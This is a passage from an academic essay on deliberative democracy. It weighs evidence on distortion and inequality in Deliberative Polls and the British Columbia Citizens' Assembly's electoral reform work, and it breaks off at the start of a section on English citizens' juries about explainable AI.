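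Sunstein gives two explanations. First, a group that leans one way will think of more arguments on that side, so its members hear a skewed sample even if everyone is sincere. Second, people want to compare well with those around them. Someone who thinks she is fairly bold may discover that others are bolder, and adjust. In some experiments, people who learned one another's positions without discussion still shifted about half as far as people who talked. No argument caused that shift, although the participants may have treated other people's opinions as evidence.

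### Three measures of distortion

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for such effects in 21 Deliberative Polls. Eleven took place in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union and one each in China, Australia and Bulgaria. Five were online. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups, about 15 people each, and covered 139 policy issues, ranging from crime to the future of the British monarchy. Each group discussed several issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs.

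They put every attitude on the same 0-to-1 scale as the closeness measure and compared each group's answers before and after deliberation. They also wrote a formula for each of three kinds of change that critics of group discussion fear.

*Homogenization* is a fall in the spread of opinion within the group. If s₁ is the standard deviation of the members' attitudes before deliberation and s₂ the standard deviation afterwards, then

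H = s₁ − s₂

The largest possible value is 0.5, reached when a group starts with half its members at 0 and half at 1 and ends in complete agreement. A negative value means the members have moved apart.

*Polarization* is movement of the group's average toward whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start. With Ā₁ and Ā₂ for the averages before and after,

P = (Ā₂ − Ā₁) × S

where S is 1 if Ā₁ was above 0.5 and −1 if it was below. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 scores 0.1, and so does one that goes from 0.4 to 0.3. A negative score is called moderation.

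*Domination* is movement of the group's average toward the initial views of its socially advantaged members:

D = (Ā₂ − Ā₁) × R

where R is 1 if the advantaged members' initial average was above the whole group's and −1 if it was below. Luskin and colleagues calculated this for men, for people with more than the median education, for people with more than the median income, and for those with all three advantages. A negative score means that the group moved away from the advantaged members' views.

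### How much distortion the polls showed

All three effects were close to zero on average, and only homogenization occurred in more than half of the pairs.

| Measure | Average score | Share of pairs with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
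| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | −0.015 | 46.6% |

Several of these averages, including the one for homogenization, differ from zero by more than chance would explain, but with 2,601 observations even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. Luskin and colleagues use an invented group of twenty to show how small 0.013 is. Four members start at 0.6, and two each at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.245. If just two members move, one from 0.2 to 0.3 and the other from 1 to 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.230. H is then 0.015, which is more than the polls produced on average. The polarization score is just as modest. If five of the twenty moved down by 0.1 each, P would be −0.025.

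The participants did change their opinions; otherwise these figures would mean little. The average group's mean attitude moved by 0.092 in one direction or the other (the net change), and the average individual moved by 0.203 (the gross change), a fifth of the whole scale. On a five-point questionnaire, a gross change of that size would require nearly two thirds of the participants to pick a different answer.

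### What the small averages can show

Luskin and colleagues infer that the participants were mostly weighing arguments. If social dynamics, such as seeking approval, avoiding disagreement and deferring to confident speakers, drove the changes in opinion, all three scores should be clearly positive. Weighing the merits should instead move people toward their full-consideration attitudes, the views they would hold after unlimited information and thought, which may lie in any direction. The researchers reason that some everyday forces, such as like-minded company and partisan media, make people's opinions too extreme, while others, such as ignorance and inattention, keep them too moderate. Good deliberation would undo both. If the two sorts of force are about equally strong, each of the three effects should occur about half the time, which is roughly what happened.

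The first half of this argument is sound. If conformity had been the main cause of opinion change in these polls, homogenization should have been much larger than it was. The results are good evidence against the claim that group discussion always polarizes people or always favours the well-off.

The scores are much weaker evidence of good reasoning. Nobody has measured a full-consideration attitude, so a score near zero cannot show that participants came closer to theirs. People who changed their answers at random would also produce averages near zero. The prediction of a half-and-half split also rests on the guess that the outside forces are equally strong, which the researchers call the safest guess available. Suppose most members of a group start at 0.55 because they have never thought about an issue, and full consideration would take them to 0.8. Perfect deliberation would then give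 a polarization score of 0.25, so a high score does not establish that a discussion was bad. *Internal dynamics at work* (Lindell 2023) notes that some democratic theorists regard such polarization as clarification, because the members have found out what they really want.

Averages can also conceal large errors in opposite directions. A group's polarization score has the same size as its net change, so a rough calculation from the published figures shows that the groups that polarized moved about 0.08 toward the nearer extreme, and the groups that moderated moved about 0.10 the other way. A group of twenty would shift by 0.08 if sixteen of its members each moved a tenth of the scale in the same direction. Some of this movement is chance, since the average of fifteen people's answers will drift a little whenever they answer twice. The rest could be distortion in some groups and correction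 in others. A Deliberative Poll has some protection against this because it pools the results of about eighteen small groups. A single citizens' jury lacks that protection because it is only one group, and the average over 372 groups does not show whether that one went wrong.

The Helensburgh jury shows how little the polarization score may reveal about a particular group. Its average view of wind power fell from about 0.52 to about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, a drastic move from neutrality to firm opposition. But because the jury began slightly above the midpoint, the formula gives P = −0.36, which counts as strong moderation. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge in a note that a group can "moderate" in this sense and end up more extreme.

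The domination score has a similar weakness. It depends on whether the advantaged members started above or below the group's average, but not on how far. If the men in a group start at 0.61 and the whole group at 0.60, the men have almost no distinct view for anyone to defer to, but the group's next movement still counts as domination or its opposite. Such cases are close to random and pull the overall results toward 50 per cent. The score would also miss domination by people with advantages other than sex, education or income, such as a loud voice or a career in sales.

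The researchers also looked at the two sides separately. Women moved 0.027 toward the men's initial average, and men moved 0.033 toward the women's. The better educated moved 0.057 toward the less educated, who moved 0.023 toward them. Some of this movement may be mutual persuasion. But when two halves of a small group differ partly by chance on one questionnaire, they will tend to differ less on the next, regardless of what anyone says in between.

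The three measures cannot detect errors that everyone shares. If all the members of a group believe the same falsehood and nobody corrects it, their opinions may not change, and all three scores will then be zero. Lindell describes a Finnish study in which citizens discussed immigration in groups with few immigrants. Opinions became more hostile to immigration, and the researchers identified the scarcity of immigrants as an important reason. The shift in opinion gave some warning of bias, but there would have been no shift to measure if the participants had started out uniformly hostile and stayed that way. Kawall argues that other people can see a prejudice one cannot see in oneself, but this assumes that somebody in the room does not share it. When a minority of citizens lack a bias, better recruitment can bring them in, so the gap is one of degree. Recruitment cannot do the same for the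 errors Gabriel worries about, because nearly everyone shares them, so that gap is one of kind.

Finally, Fishkin, who devised the Deliberative Poll, is one of the four authors, and Luskin has long worked on the method with him. Their involvement is a reason for others to repeat the analysis, which they can do because the data are public. It is not a reason to dismiss the results, and none of the objections above depends on it.

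### Who speaks and who gets a hearing

Domination in the everyday sense means that some people talk over others, or that nobody takes some members seriously. A group can treat its women badly without moving toward the men's opinions, so evidence of this kind of domination has to come from recordings of the discussions.

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, ran an experiment with such recordings. They recruited 470 students and local residents at two sites in the United States and divided them into 94 groups of five. Each group had to choose the most just principle for redistributing money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling errors. The options ranged from letting everyone keep their own earnings to sharing everything equally. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five,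 and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. The discussions had no moderator and lasted 25 minutes on average. The researchers recorded each person on a separate microphone track so they could measure exactly how long each one spoke.

In a group of five, an equal share of the talking is 20 per cent. In mixed groups, the average man and the average woman had the following shares.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
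|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

In groups that decided by majority, a lone woman spoke about 60 per cent as much as each of the men. Under unanimity, the gap for one or two women was small enough to be chance. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that a group that needs every vote has to draw in its minority. Unanimity also helped men when they were the minority, so a lone man among four women spoke for 29 per cent of the time. Under majority rule, women spoke as much as men only when there were four of them. Three women still spoke far less than the men, which does not fit the researchers' theory well. The researchers suggest that women may need a large majority or that the result is noise, which is possible because each cell of the table rests on only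 six to ten groups.

After the discussion, everyone named the group's most influential member, and people who had talked more received more votes. Nearly 70 per cent of the women received no votes. In a follow-up analysis, *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that when women were few and the group decided by majority rule, other members' interruptions of them were more often negative than positive, and the women then lost influence in their own eyes and in others'.

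The groups most like an ordinary mini-public had two or three women and decided by majority, and women spoke less in both kinds of group. Recruiting equal numbers of men and women therefore does not guarantee an equal discussion. But these conversations were short and unmoderated, with no briefing or witnesses, and all the participants were white. The researchers left out other racial groups because varying racial composition would have required a much larger experiment.

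Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, replies to critics of this sort with evidence from five American Deliberative Polls, which had 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in speaking time, word count or number of statements. In the poll on health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each and white participants for 13. The share of groups that moved toward the opinions of an advantaged category was 51.5 per cent for men, 52.6 per cent for people with higher incomes, 54.2 per cent for university graduates and 48.4 per cent for white participants. Siu also found that groups with more highly educated members, and groups with more white members, gave fewer reasons for their opinions, perhaps because people with social standing feel less need to justify themselves.

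The result on reasons is surprising and deserves replication. The claim that privilege had no effect on influence goes further than the data. To test whether people who talk more have more influence, Siu could use only two of the five polls, because the transcripts of the other three did not identify the speakers. None of the five coefficients was statistically significant, but with so little data the test could easily have missed a real effect. In one poll, 71.4 per cent of the groups moved toward the opinions of the more highly educated. Siu is deputy director of Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy, so this reply, like the study by Luskin and colleagues, comes from people who run such polls.

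Even so, Siu's findings are largely compatible with those of Karpowitz and colleagues. Siu's groups had trained moderators who invited quiet members to speak. In the four online polls, participants queued to speak, and the moderator could mute anyone who spoke for too long. The groups also had no decision to make, so neither majority rule nor unanimity applied. Together, the two studies suggest that men talk more when nobody manages the discussion, and that firm management of turns can largely prevent this. The moderators may also have an influence of their own.

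### Answering the same question twice

Luskin and colleagues report no comparison with people who filled in both questionnaires without deliberating. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) included this comparison for two large online Deliberative Polls, held in 2022 and 2023, with a combined 7,871 participants and 7,195 controls. They studied whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. If everyone in a group moves halfway toward the average, opinions converge but the most enthusiastic member remains the most enthusiastic. If some enthusiasts and sceptics switch sides, the spread of opinion may stay the same although many people have changed their minds.

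To tell these apart, the researchers used Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Take every possible pair of participants and check whether the one who supported a proposal more strongly at first still does so afterwards. Then

τ = (share of pairs that keep their order) − (share of pairs that reverse it)

which is 1 if nobody has changed places and about 0 if the second set of answers is unrelated to the first. The median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls in 2022, and 0.327 against 0.385 in 2023. It was lower for participants on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second, so the effect of deliberation is very consistent.

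The difference is also small. A τ of 0.296 means that about 35 per cent of pairs in the 2022 control group reversed their order between two questionnaires, with no briefing or discussion, compared with about 38 per cent among those who deliberated. In 2023 the figures were 31 per cent for the control group and 34 per cent for those who deliberated. Most of the reshuffling would therefore happen even if people only answered the same questions twice. Goyal and colleagues take the additional reshuffling as a sign of engagement with the arguments, and it may be, but confusion would also lower τ.

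In the control groups, merely answering the questions again reduced the variance of opinion by about 6 or 7 per cent on the median question. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.245, like the invented group of twenty, the standard deviation would fall by 0.007 or 0.008. If the 21 older polls were similar in this respect, more than half of their average homogenization of 0.013 had nothing to do with discussion. This strengthens the case against conformity, but it also means that before-and-after figures without a control group are weak evidence about effects this small.

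Deliberation made the spread of opinion less predictable. Variance fell on nearly every question in the control groups, but among participants it rose on 39 per cent of the questions in 2022 and on 9 per cent in 2023.

In a third poll, of 617 participants from American colleges and universities, Goyal and colleagues had a language model rate 6,232 statements for support of the proposal under discussion, for justification and for novelty. Groups whose members expressed more support moved further toward the proposal. One extra point of support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a shift of 1.6 points on an opinion scale from 0 to 10. The association was stronger where statements had better justification, while novelty made no detectable difference. Participants who had said nothing about a proposal showed the same pattern, with a shift of 1.19 points, so people were not just persuading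 themselves by speaking.

The researchers conclude that people respond selectively to well-reasoned arguments, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The strongest predictor of opinion change was how much support people heard around them, as one would expect if people were conforming. Each additional point for justification on a five-point scale strengthened that association by less than a third. The model also scored statements highly for justification if they included "examples or anecdotes", so a moving story about one family would score well even if it was untypical. The poll had no control group, and participants may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already persuaded them.

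### The features that juries and assemblies lack

Luskin and colleagues do not claim that their results hold for mini-publics in general. They say that other formats sometimes do produce strong homogenization, polarization and domination, and they credit three features of the Deliberative Poll with preventing them:

- Participants reach no joint verdict and nobody asks them to agree.
- Moderators discourage them from announcing their overall position along the way, so there are no interim votes or shows of hands.
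- Organizers draw a random sample and then assign its members to small groups at random, which makes each group a mixture of people and views.

Sunstein reached a similar explanation. In the 1999 paper he thought that much of Fishkin's data supported the law of group polarization, and he attributed most of the exceptions to noise and the briefing materials. A year later, in *Deliberative Trouble?*, Sunstein (2000) concluded that Deliberative Polls really are different. In a British poll on crime, for instance, the share of participants who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent, when under the law the majority should have grown. He pointed to the lack of a group decision, the diversity of the groups, the moderators, and the balanced written materials, which supply arguments that a one-sided group would not think of.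 He added that giving both sides equal weight should itself shrink large majorities. The slight moderation in the 21 polls could therefore be partly due to the briefing.

Citizens' juries and assemblies usually share the balanced materials, the moderators and some form of random selection. They lack the first feature by design, and many also take votes or shows of hands during deliberation. An assembly of 100 can assign people to tables at random and reshuffle them, but a jury of 15 has little room to do this and may do much of its work as a single group. The closest experimental evidence for juries, a study of mock juries that Sunstein cites, is not encouraging. Members first rated how severely a company deserved punishment and then agreed on a rating together. The joint rating tended to be higher than the median member's when individual ratings were high, and lower when they were low. These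 juries were mixed groups, so diversity alone did not prevent the shift.

Nobody knows how much each feature contributes. All 21 polls had all three, so there were no polls without one of them for comparison. Luskin and colleagues admit that there is little systematic evidence on particular features apart from the experiment on gender and decision rules. Anyone who does want a joint verdict faces a trade-off in choosing a decision rule. In that experiment, requiring unanimity gave outnumbered women a fairer share of the discussion, but Sunstein warns that it can pull a group toward its most extreme members if they are also the most stubborn.

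Organizers can avoid most of this problem by collecting confidential individual answers before the group drafts anything, so the lack of these features is a matter of degree. Farrell and colleagues would object that a mini-public that only polls its members has not done its job, and a government that wants advice may well agree. For the stand-in claim, though, the individual answers are better evidence, because the Public Justification Principle applies to each citizen individually, and a joint verdict adds only the concessions members made to reach it.

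## Time: the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly

In British Columbia, Canada, 160 residents spent most of 2004 on the single question of how the province should elect its legislature. The Scottish jurors spent two days on wind farms, the Bloomfield jurors spent four on their road, and AI companies have given their panels only hours. If lack of time were the main thing separating mini-publics from idealized citizens, the British Columbia residents should have come closer to the ideal than almost anyone. Their fellow voters, who had done none of the studying, then had to decide whether to accept the result.

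British Columbia used first-past-the-post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins the seat. Under this system, the party with the most votes lost the 1996 election, and in 2001 the opposition won 42 per cent of the vote but only two of the 79 seats. The Liberal Party, which won in 2001, had promised a randomly selected assembly to review the system and a referendum on any change the assembly proposed.

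### Eleven months on one question

*Making Every Vote Count* (2004), the final report of the British Columbia Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, gives a full account of how the assembly worked. Staff sent letters to 23,034 people from the voters' list, and 1,715 of them, about one in thirteen, replied that they were willing to take part. Of these, 964 came to a selection meeting, where staff drew names from a hat until they had one man and one woman from each district. The draw produced no First Nations members, so the government changed the rules to add two. The people who volunteered were probably more interested in politics than their neighbours, and the members were certainly committed, since only one withdrew in eleven months.

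From January to March the members attended six weekend sessions on voting systems. Two political scientists, Kenneth Carty and Campbell Sharman, designed and taught the course, and graduate students led discussions in twelve small groups after each lecture. In May and June, panels of four to sixteen members held 50 public hearings around the province, where 383 people gave presentations. The members also received 1,603 written submissions. From September to November they met again to decide. The long schedule had a clear advantage over a jury's because it let the members choose witnesses themselves. In the autumn they invited speakers who had impressed them at the hearings, whereas the Scottish jurors heard only the people the organizers had picked.

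The members worked from three values: seats in proportion to votes, effective local representation and more choice for voters. They then built two complete systems around these values. One was mixed-member proportional (MMP), in which some legislators represent districts and others come from party lists, to bring each party's total into line with its share of the vote. The other was the single transferable vote (STV), in which each district elects several legislators and voters rank the candidates. A candidate who reaches a quota wins a seat. In a district with five seats and 60,000 valid ballots, the usual quota is 10,001, the smallest number that no more than five candidates can reach. A winner's votes above the quota pass to those voters' next choices. If nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated, and those votes also pass to the voters' next choices.

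On 23 October 2004 the members chose STV over MMP by 123 votes to 31. The next day they voted 142 to 11 against keeping first-past-the-post, and 146 to 7 for recommending their version of STV, which they called BC-STV. At least 23 of the 31 members who had preferred MMP must have voted for BC-STV, so nearly everyone endorsed it in the sense of preferring it to no change.

Solidarity may explain part of the near-unanimity. Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, point out that because the assembly could only make proposals, its members had a shared interest in its credibility. After working together for eleven months, members may also have been reluctant to dissent at the end.

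### How far the members moved

Warren and Gastil conclude that the process turned lay citizens into "relative experts" on voting systems and on what people in the province wanted from them. Lang (2007) argues in *But Is It for Real?* that whether such a process gives citizens real power depends partly on how their interests and arguments take shape during it. So the members' final views were partly a product of the Assembly, as one would expect on a subject few people have thought about.

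The members' views ended up far from the public's. Ipsos' *No BC-STV Survey* (2009), an April poll for the campaign against BC-STV, found that 76 per cent of respondents considered the existing system very or somewhat fair, whereas 93 per cent of the Assembly had voted to abandon it. Deliberation cannot account for all of this difference. The poll came more than four years later and asked a different question, and people who volunteer for an assembly on electoral reform may dislike the current system from the start. The presentations and submissions also overwhelmingly favoured a new system, so the members heard a skewed sample of opinion in the middle of their work. Nobody ran a shorter assembly on the same question, so we cannot tell which of the members' conclusions needed eleven months rather than a weekend.

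### Two referendums

The government required BC-STV to win both a set share of the total vote and a majority in enough districts. The figures come from the *Statement of Votes* (2010), the official record of Elections BC, the province's election office.

| | 17 May 2005 | 12 May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for BC-STV | 57.69% | 39.09% |
| Vote required | 60% | 60% |
| Districts with a majority for BC-STV | 77 of 79 | 8 of 85 |
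| Districts required | 48 | 51 |

After the near miss in 2005, the government said that voters had lacked important information about what the new districts would look like. It had a commission draw them and gave the campaigns for and against the proposal $500,000 each. Voters in 2009 therefore had more information available than in 2005, but far fewer of them voted for the proposal.

Many voters seem to have relied on the Assembly in the 2005 vote. Cutler, Johnston and colleagues studied that vote in *Deliberation, information, and trust* (2009), and Warren and Gastil summarize their findings. Most voters knew little about STV. About three-fifths, whom Cutler and colleagues call "distrustful populists", wanted to know whether the members were people like themselves who had the public interest in mind. A more educated group also wanted to know whether the members were competent. In both groups,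 people who knew more about the Assembly were more likely to vote yes. Some of this correlation may arise because people who already wanted reform had more reason to follow the Assembly's work.

Carty, Cutler and Fournier (2009), in *Who Killed BC-STV?*, compared surveys from the two votes. By 2009 the Assembly's influence had almost disappeared. Support fell from about half to one in five among Liberal voters, and from 63 to 43 per cent among people who had not yet chosen a party. It hardly changed among New Democratic Party and Green supporters. Liberals had come to think better of strong single-party governments, which first-past-the-post tends to produce, and their own party was then leading one. The ballot also changed, from asking in 2005 whether the province should adopt the system "recommended by" the Assembly to offering in 2009 a choice between that system and the existing one.

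Knowledge had barely improved. Voters in 2009 answered an average of 2.5 out of six factual questions about STV correctly, and more than a third said they knew nothing about it. Those who knew more liked STV more, except among Liberals, where knowledge made no difference. Carty and colleagues conclude that greater knowledge of BC-STV did not cause its defeat. That seems right, although Carty had taught the Assembly's course and was not a detached observer. Warren and Gastil take the defeat as further evidence that support in the first vote had come from trust in the Assembly. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the political mood and the ballot also changed as the Assembly faded from memory.

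### Lafont's objection

The 2005 vote looks like a sensible division of labour, in which a few people study a question and the rest rely on them. The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks it is a mistake to call this self-government. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont 2017) mainly opposes giving mini-publics the power to make decisions, but its argument also covers voters who follow a recommendation in a referendum. The argument runs roughly as follows.

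1. Citizens owe one another reasons for the laws they impose, and a law is democratically legitimate only if the people bound by it can endorse it as their own.
2. A random sample starts with the same spread of opinion as the public, so at that point its members mirror the public.
3. Deliberation changes the members' opinions. This is its purpose, since otherwise an ordinary poll would do.
4. The rest of the public has not deliberated, so the members' new opinions are no longer the public's.
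5. The members might still show what each outsider would have thought in their place. But they usually disagree at the end, with the same information in front of them, and an outsider cannot tell which side she would have joined.
6. To ask her to adopt the majority's view is therefore to ask for blind deference, and people who defer blindly are not governing themselves.

Steps 3 and 4 make time a difficulty. A panel that meets for an afternoon will stay close to public opinion and know little more than the public does. Members of a panel that meets for a year should be much better judges, but fewer people outside the panel will recognize their conclusions.

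Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, distinguishes three kinds of blind deference. Deference is informationally blind when a person knows nothing about the issue, reflectively blind when she has no reason at all for choosing this adviser, and politically blind when she has no reason to expect the adviser to decide as she would on reflection. Lafont objects only to political blindness. A voter who has never heard of transferable votes can follow a party that shares her aims without being politically blind. A voter who follows the Assembly because its members worked hard has a reason for her choice, but she is still politically blind, because hard-working people may have aims very different from hers.

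The "distrustful populists" had asked a more relevant question, whether the members were like them. Lafont answers that the members were ordinary citizens like them, unlike politicians, but that a representative sample is bound to include people with values opposed to theirs. She also worries that if trusting voters raise support for a proposal from 65 to 80 per cent, its opponents will face what looks like overwhelming public conviction, when part of it is only deference.

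### Whether the deference has to be blind

Some defenders of mini-publics deny that members stop being ordinary citizens. Someone who learns about voting systems at an evening class is still an ordinary citizen, and it is hard to see why learning about them in an assembly should change that. Members also go home afterwards and live under whatever they proposed. Nobody can vote them out, but they can be accountable in the sense of having to explain themselves, as the British Columbia members did in open meetings, with all their materials online. This is a good answer to the charge that mini-publics create a new elite, but a weaker one to Lafont, whose argument does not need that charge. An ordinary citizen who has studied a question for a year may still have reached a conclusion that her neighbours would not have reached. Explanations help only the people who hear them, and by 2009 few voters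 were paying attention.

A better reply is to dispute step 5. Lafont holds that an outsider has no more reason to think the majority shares her values than to think the minority does. That cannot be right when the majority is large. If the members are a fair sample, and the outsider knows of nothing that sets her apart from them, her chance of agreeing with the majority equals the majority's share. That chance is 58 per cent for the Bloomfield jury's vote of seven to five, 80 per cent for the choice of STV over MMP, and 95 per cent for the final recommendation. Lafont defines blind deference as the limiting case in which a person has no reason to expect agreement, so a chance of 95 per cent falls well outside it. In an exchange with the political theorist Robert Goodin, Lafont also agrees that citizens are not deferring blindly if they defer to majorities because majority rule gives their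 own views the best chance of winning.

However, many voters know of a way they differ from the Assembly's members. A Liberal in 2009 who valued single-party government had good reason to doubt that she would have sided with people who put proportionality among their basic values, so 95 per cent is the wrong figure for her. Organizers could give her a better one by publishing the final votes of members who began with views like hers. If most of them had changed their minds, she would have reason to reconsider, and if none had, she could ignore the headline figure. The Assembly's published votes are not broken down by members' initial views.

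Deference can also be conditional. André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg, two of the critics whom Lafont answers, propose that citizens rely on a mini-public mainly when the issue is suited to one and they have no firm opinion. Electoral reform is well suited, because politicians have a stake in the rules that elected them. They add that a citizen should look into the reasons if the recommendation contradicts what she thinks or the vote was close. Lafont finds this advice plausible but doubts that it describes deference, since a person who checks the reasons is making up her own mind. The remaining dispute is about voters who have no opinion and follow the recommendation without checking, and there were probably a great many of them in 2005.

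An experiment in Oregon suggests that voters need only a little information to stop being wholly passive. Warren and Gastil describe a panel of 24 Oregon voters who spent five days in 2010 considering a proposal for mandatory minimum sentences. Almost 70 per cent of the public supported the proposal, but the panel opposed it by 21 to 3. Its members wrote a one-page statement of their main findings and the arguments on both sides for the official pamphlet sent to every registered household. In an online survey experiment, about two-thirds of people who had not seen the statement supported the proposal, compared with 40 per cent of those who had read it. The readers did not become more certain of their position, but they were more likely to think that they needed more information, which suggests that they were not simply obeying the panel. Oregon still passed the measure, perhaps because too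 few voters read the statement.

### The same dilemma in theory

Philosophers who work with imagined citizens face a version of this problem. Nicholas Wolterstorff and David Enoch object that idealization replaces the people a law binds with people who do not exist. Suppose a woman rejects a law, but it counts as justified to her because her idealized self would accept it. She will still have to pay the fine, and her idealized self's agreement is no comfort to her. Public justification was supposed to express respect for the people under the law, but Wolterstorff and Enoch argue that it can become disrespectful and even authoritarian if a theorist may set aside what they actually think.

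This objection goes deeper than Lafont's. Lafont asks whether a decision matches what the outsider would have decided if she had thought about it with the relevant information. Lafont's test for blindness thus relies on an idealized citizen, the device that Wolterstorff and Enoch distrust. They could say that even a perfect match would not settle the matter, since the actual woman still says no. Lafont would partly agree, because she wants mini-publics to start public arguments that bring people's actual views into line with those they would hold after informed thought.

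The philosopher Kevin Vallier defends idealization on two conditions. The standards a theorist uses to correct people, such as norms of rationality and information, must rest on commitments that the large majority of the public already has. The idealization must also be moderate, never crediting people with reasons too far from their actual commitments. Gaus's requirement of a "respectable amount" of good reasoning serves the same purpose, since the reasoning starts from what the person herself believes and values. The resident who opposed fluoride because of a false claim about poison is an easy case for both. She cares about her health and thinks claims about poisons should be true, so correcting her holds her to her own standards.

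The defence works best for simple errors of this kind. But if the standards need only suit a large majority, some people will be judged by standards they do not share, and Wolterstorff and Enoch can raise their complaint on those people's behalf. Lafont's outsiders who would have sided with the minority are in much the same position.

### Moderate for whom?

By the usual definitions, a year-long assembly is a case of moderate idealization, because six weekends of lectures and an autumn of debate fall far short of full information. But Vallier's second condition concerns how far the resulting reasons are from people's present commitments. The assembly's length does not measure that distance, because a long inquiry may produce reasons close to the commitments people started with.

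This test gives different results for the two parts of the recommendation. The case against first-past-the-post was close to what many people already thought. In 2009, according to Carty and colleagues, three-quarters of the province found it unacceptable for a party to win a majority of seats without a majority of votes, which first-past-the-post regularly allows. Yet 76 per cent told Ipsos that the system was fair. If both surveys are accurate, at least about half the population held both opinions. A short course would bring out the conflict, and a person who then turned against the system would be following one of her own commitments. But she could also keep her view that the system is fair and accept such majorities. Liberal voters had become more tolerant of them, and Vallier's condition would make it hard to tell these voters that they had reason to reject the system.

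The preference for STV over MMP took much more reasoning to reach. It rested on a detailed comparison of the two designs, and a fifth of the members who had made the comparison disagreed with the result. Hardly anyone would say that a respectable amount of reasoning about voting systems takes eleven months. Around a third of voters in 2009 did not know there was a referendum, so on Tyndal's criterion they had no responsibility to study the question. The idealization was therefore moderate for the members, who had agreed to do the work, but too strong for most people who had not agreed to it.

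Voters who knew how thoroughly the Assembly had worked were more inclined to follow it, and a defender might take this to show that the public accepts the Assembly's standard. But people often hold an adviser to a standard that they do not apply to themselves. Patients expect a surgeon to have trained for years, and her training gives them a reason to trust her choice of operation even if they don't know her reasons for it. The Assembly's thoroughness may likewise have given voters a reason to trust its choice of STV. That would not be enough for the stand-in claim, which requires that every citizen already has the members' reasons.

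Lack of time within a panel is a gap of degree, and British Columbia did more to close it than most governments would pay for. Each extra month of study, however, widens the gap between the panel and everyone else unless the public learns too. Organizers can narrow this second gap with hearings, pamphlets and published reasons, but some of it will remain as long as a few people deliberate on behalf of many, and to that extent it is a gap of kind. How long a panel should sit therefore depends on what its sponsor wants to claim. A long assembly gives better evidence of what well-informed people would accept, while a short one is a more reliable guide to the reasons ordinary citizens can recognize as their own.

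## Competence: two British citizens' juries on explainable AI

Time and balanced evidence help only people who can use them. Rawls's competent judge needs only normal intelligence, but on a technical subject she also has a lot to learn. In February 2019, two citizens' juries in England each spent five days on whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if this makes them less accurate, a question specialists still argue about.

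Whether the jurors were competent to answer depends on whether competence means understanding the material, judging which witness to trust, or weighing the values at stake. Evidence of one ability is not evidence of the others, since a patient may know what matters to her and still not know which of two surgeons to believe.

### Five days in Coventry and Manchester

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and a patient safety research centre in Manchester commissioned the juries. The ICO wanted the juries to inform guidance for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. One jury met in Coventry from 18 to 22 February and the other in Manchester from 25 February to 1 March. Each had 18 members, and both followed the same programme with the same facilitators.

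As van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 451 people applied to be jurors. The organisers chose 36 who roughly matched the English population and turned away anyone who already knew a lot about the subject. They also matched the jurors' attitudes to a national survey, so that 64 per cent of both jurors and survey respondents were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. Jurors had to apply, and 32 of the 36 came through a job website, but the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that supplied the facilitators, describes the recruitment as random selection. Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses.

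On the first two days, one witness explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and another explained the law. Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield argued for putting explanations first. On the third and fourth days, the jurors considered four scenarios. The National Health Service (NHS) used AI to diagnose strokes in one and to match donated kidneys with patients in another. In the other two, a company used it to shortlist job applicants, and a police force used it to choose which offenders to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. The computer scientist Allan Tucker explained what the AI might do in each case, and the jurors watched video interviews with people who had first-hand knowledge of the field.

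For every scenario there were three imaginary systems, with accuracy levels set out in the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019):

- System A, an expert system, is right 75 per cent of the time, and a person can trace its reasoning from start to end.
- System B, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, is right 85 per cent of the time, about as often as a human expert. It shows which factors matter but not how they matter.
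- System C, which uses deep learning, is right 95 per cent of the time and gives no explanation.

The jurors discussed the systems in small groups and then voted anonymously.

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C | Jurors who called an explanation very or fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
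| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

### What the jurors chose and why

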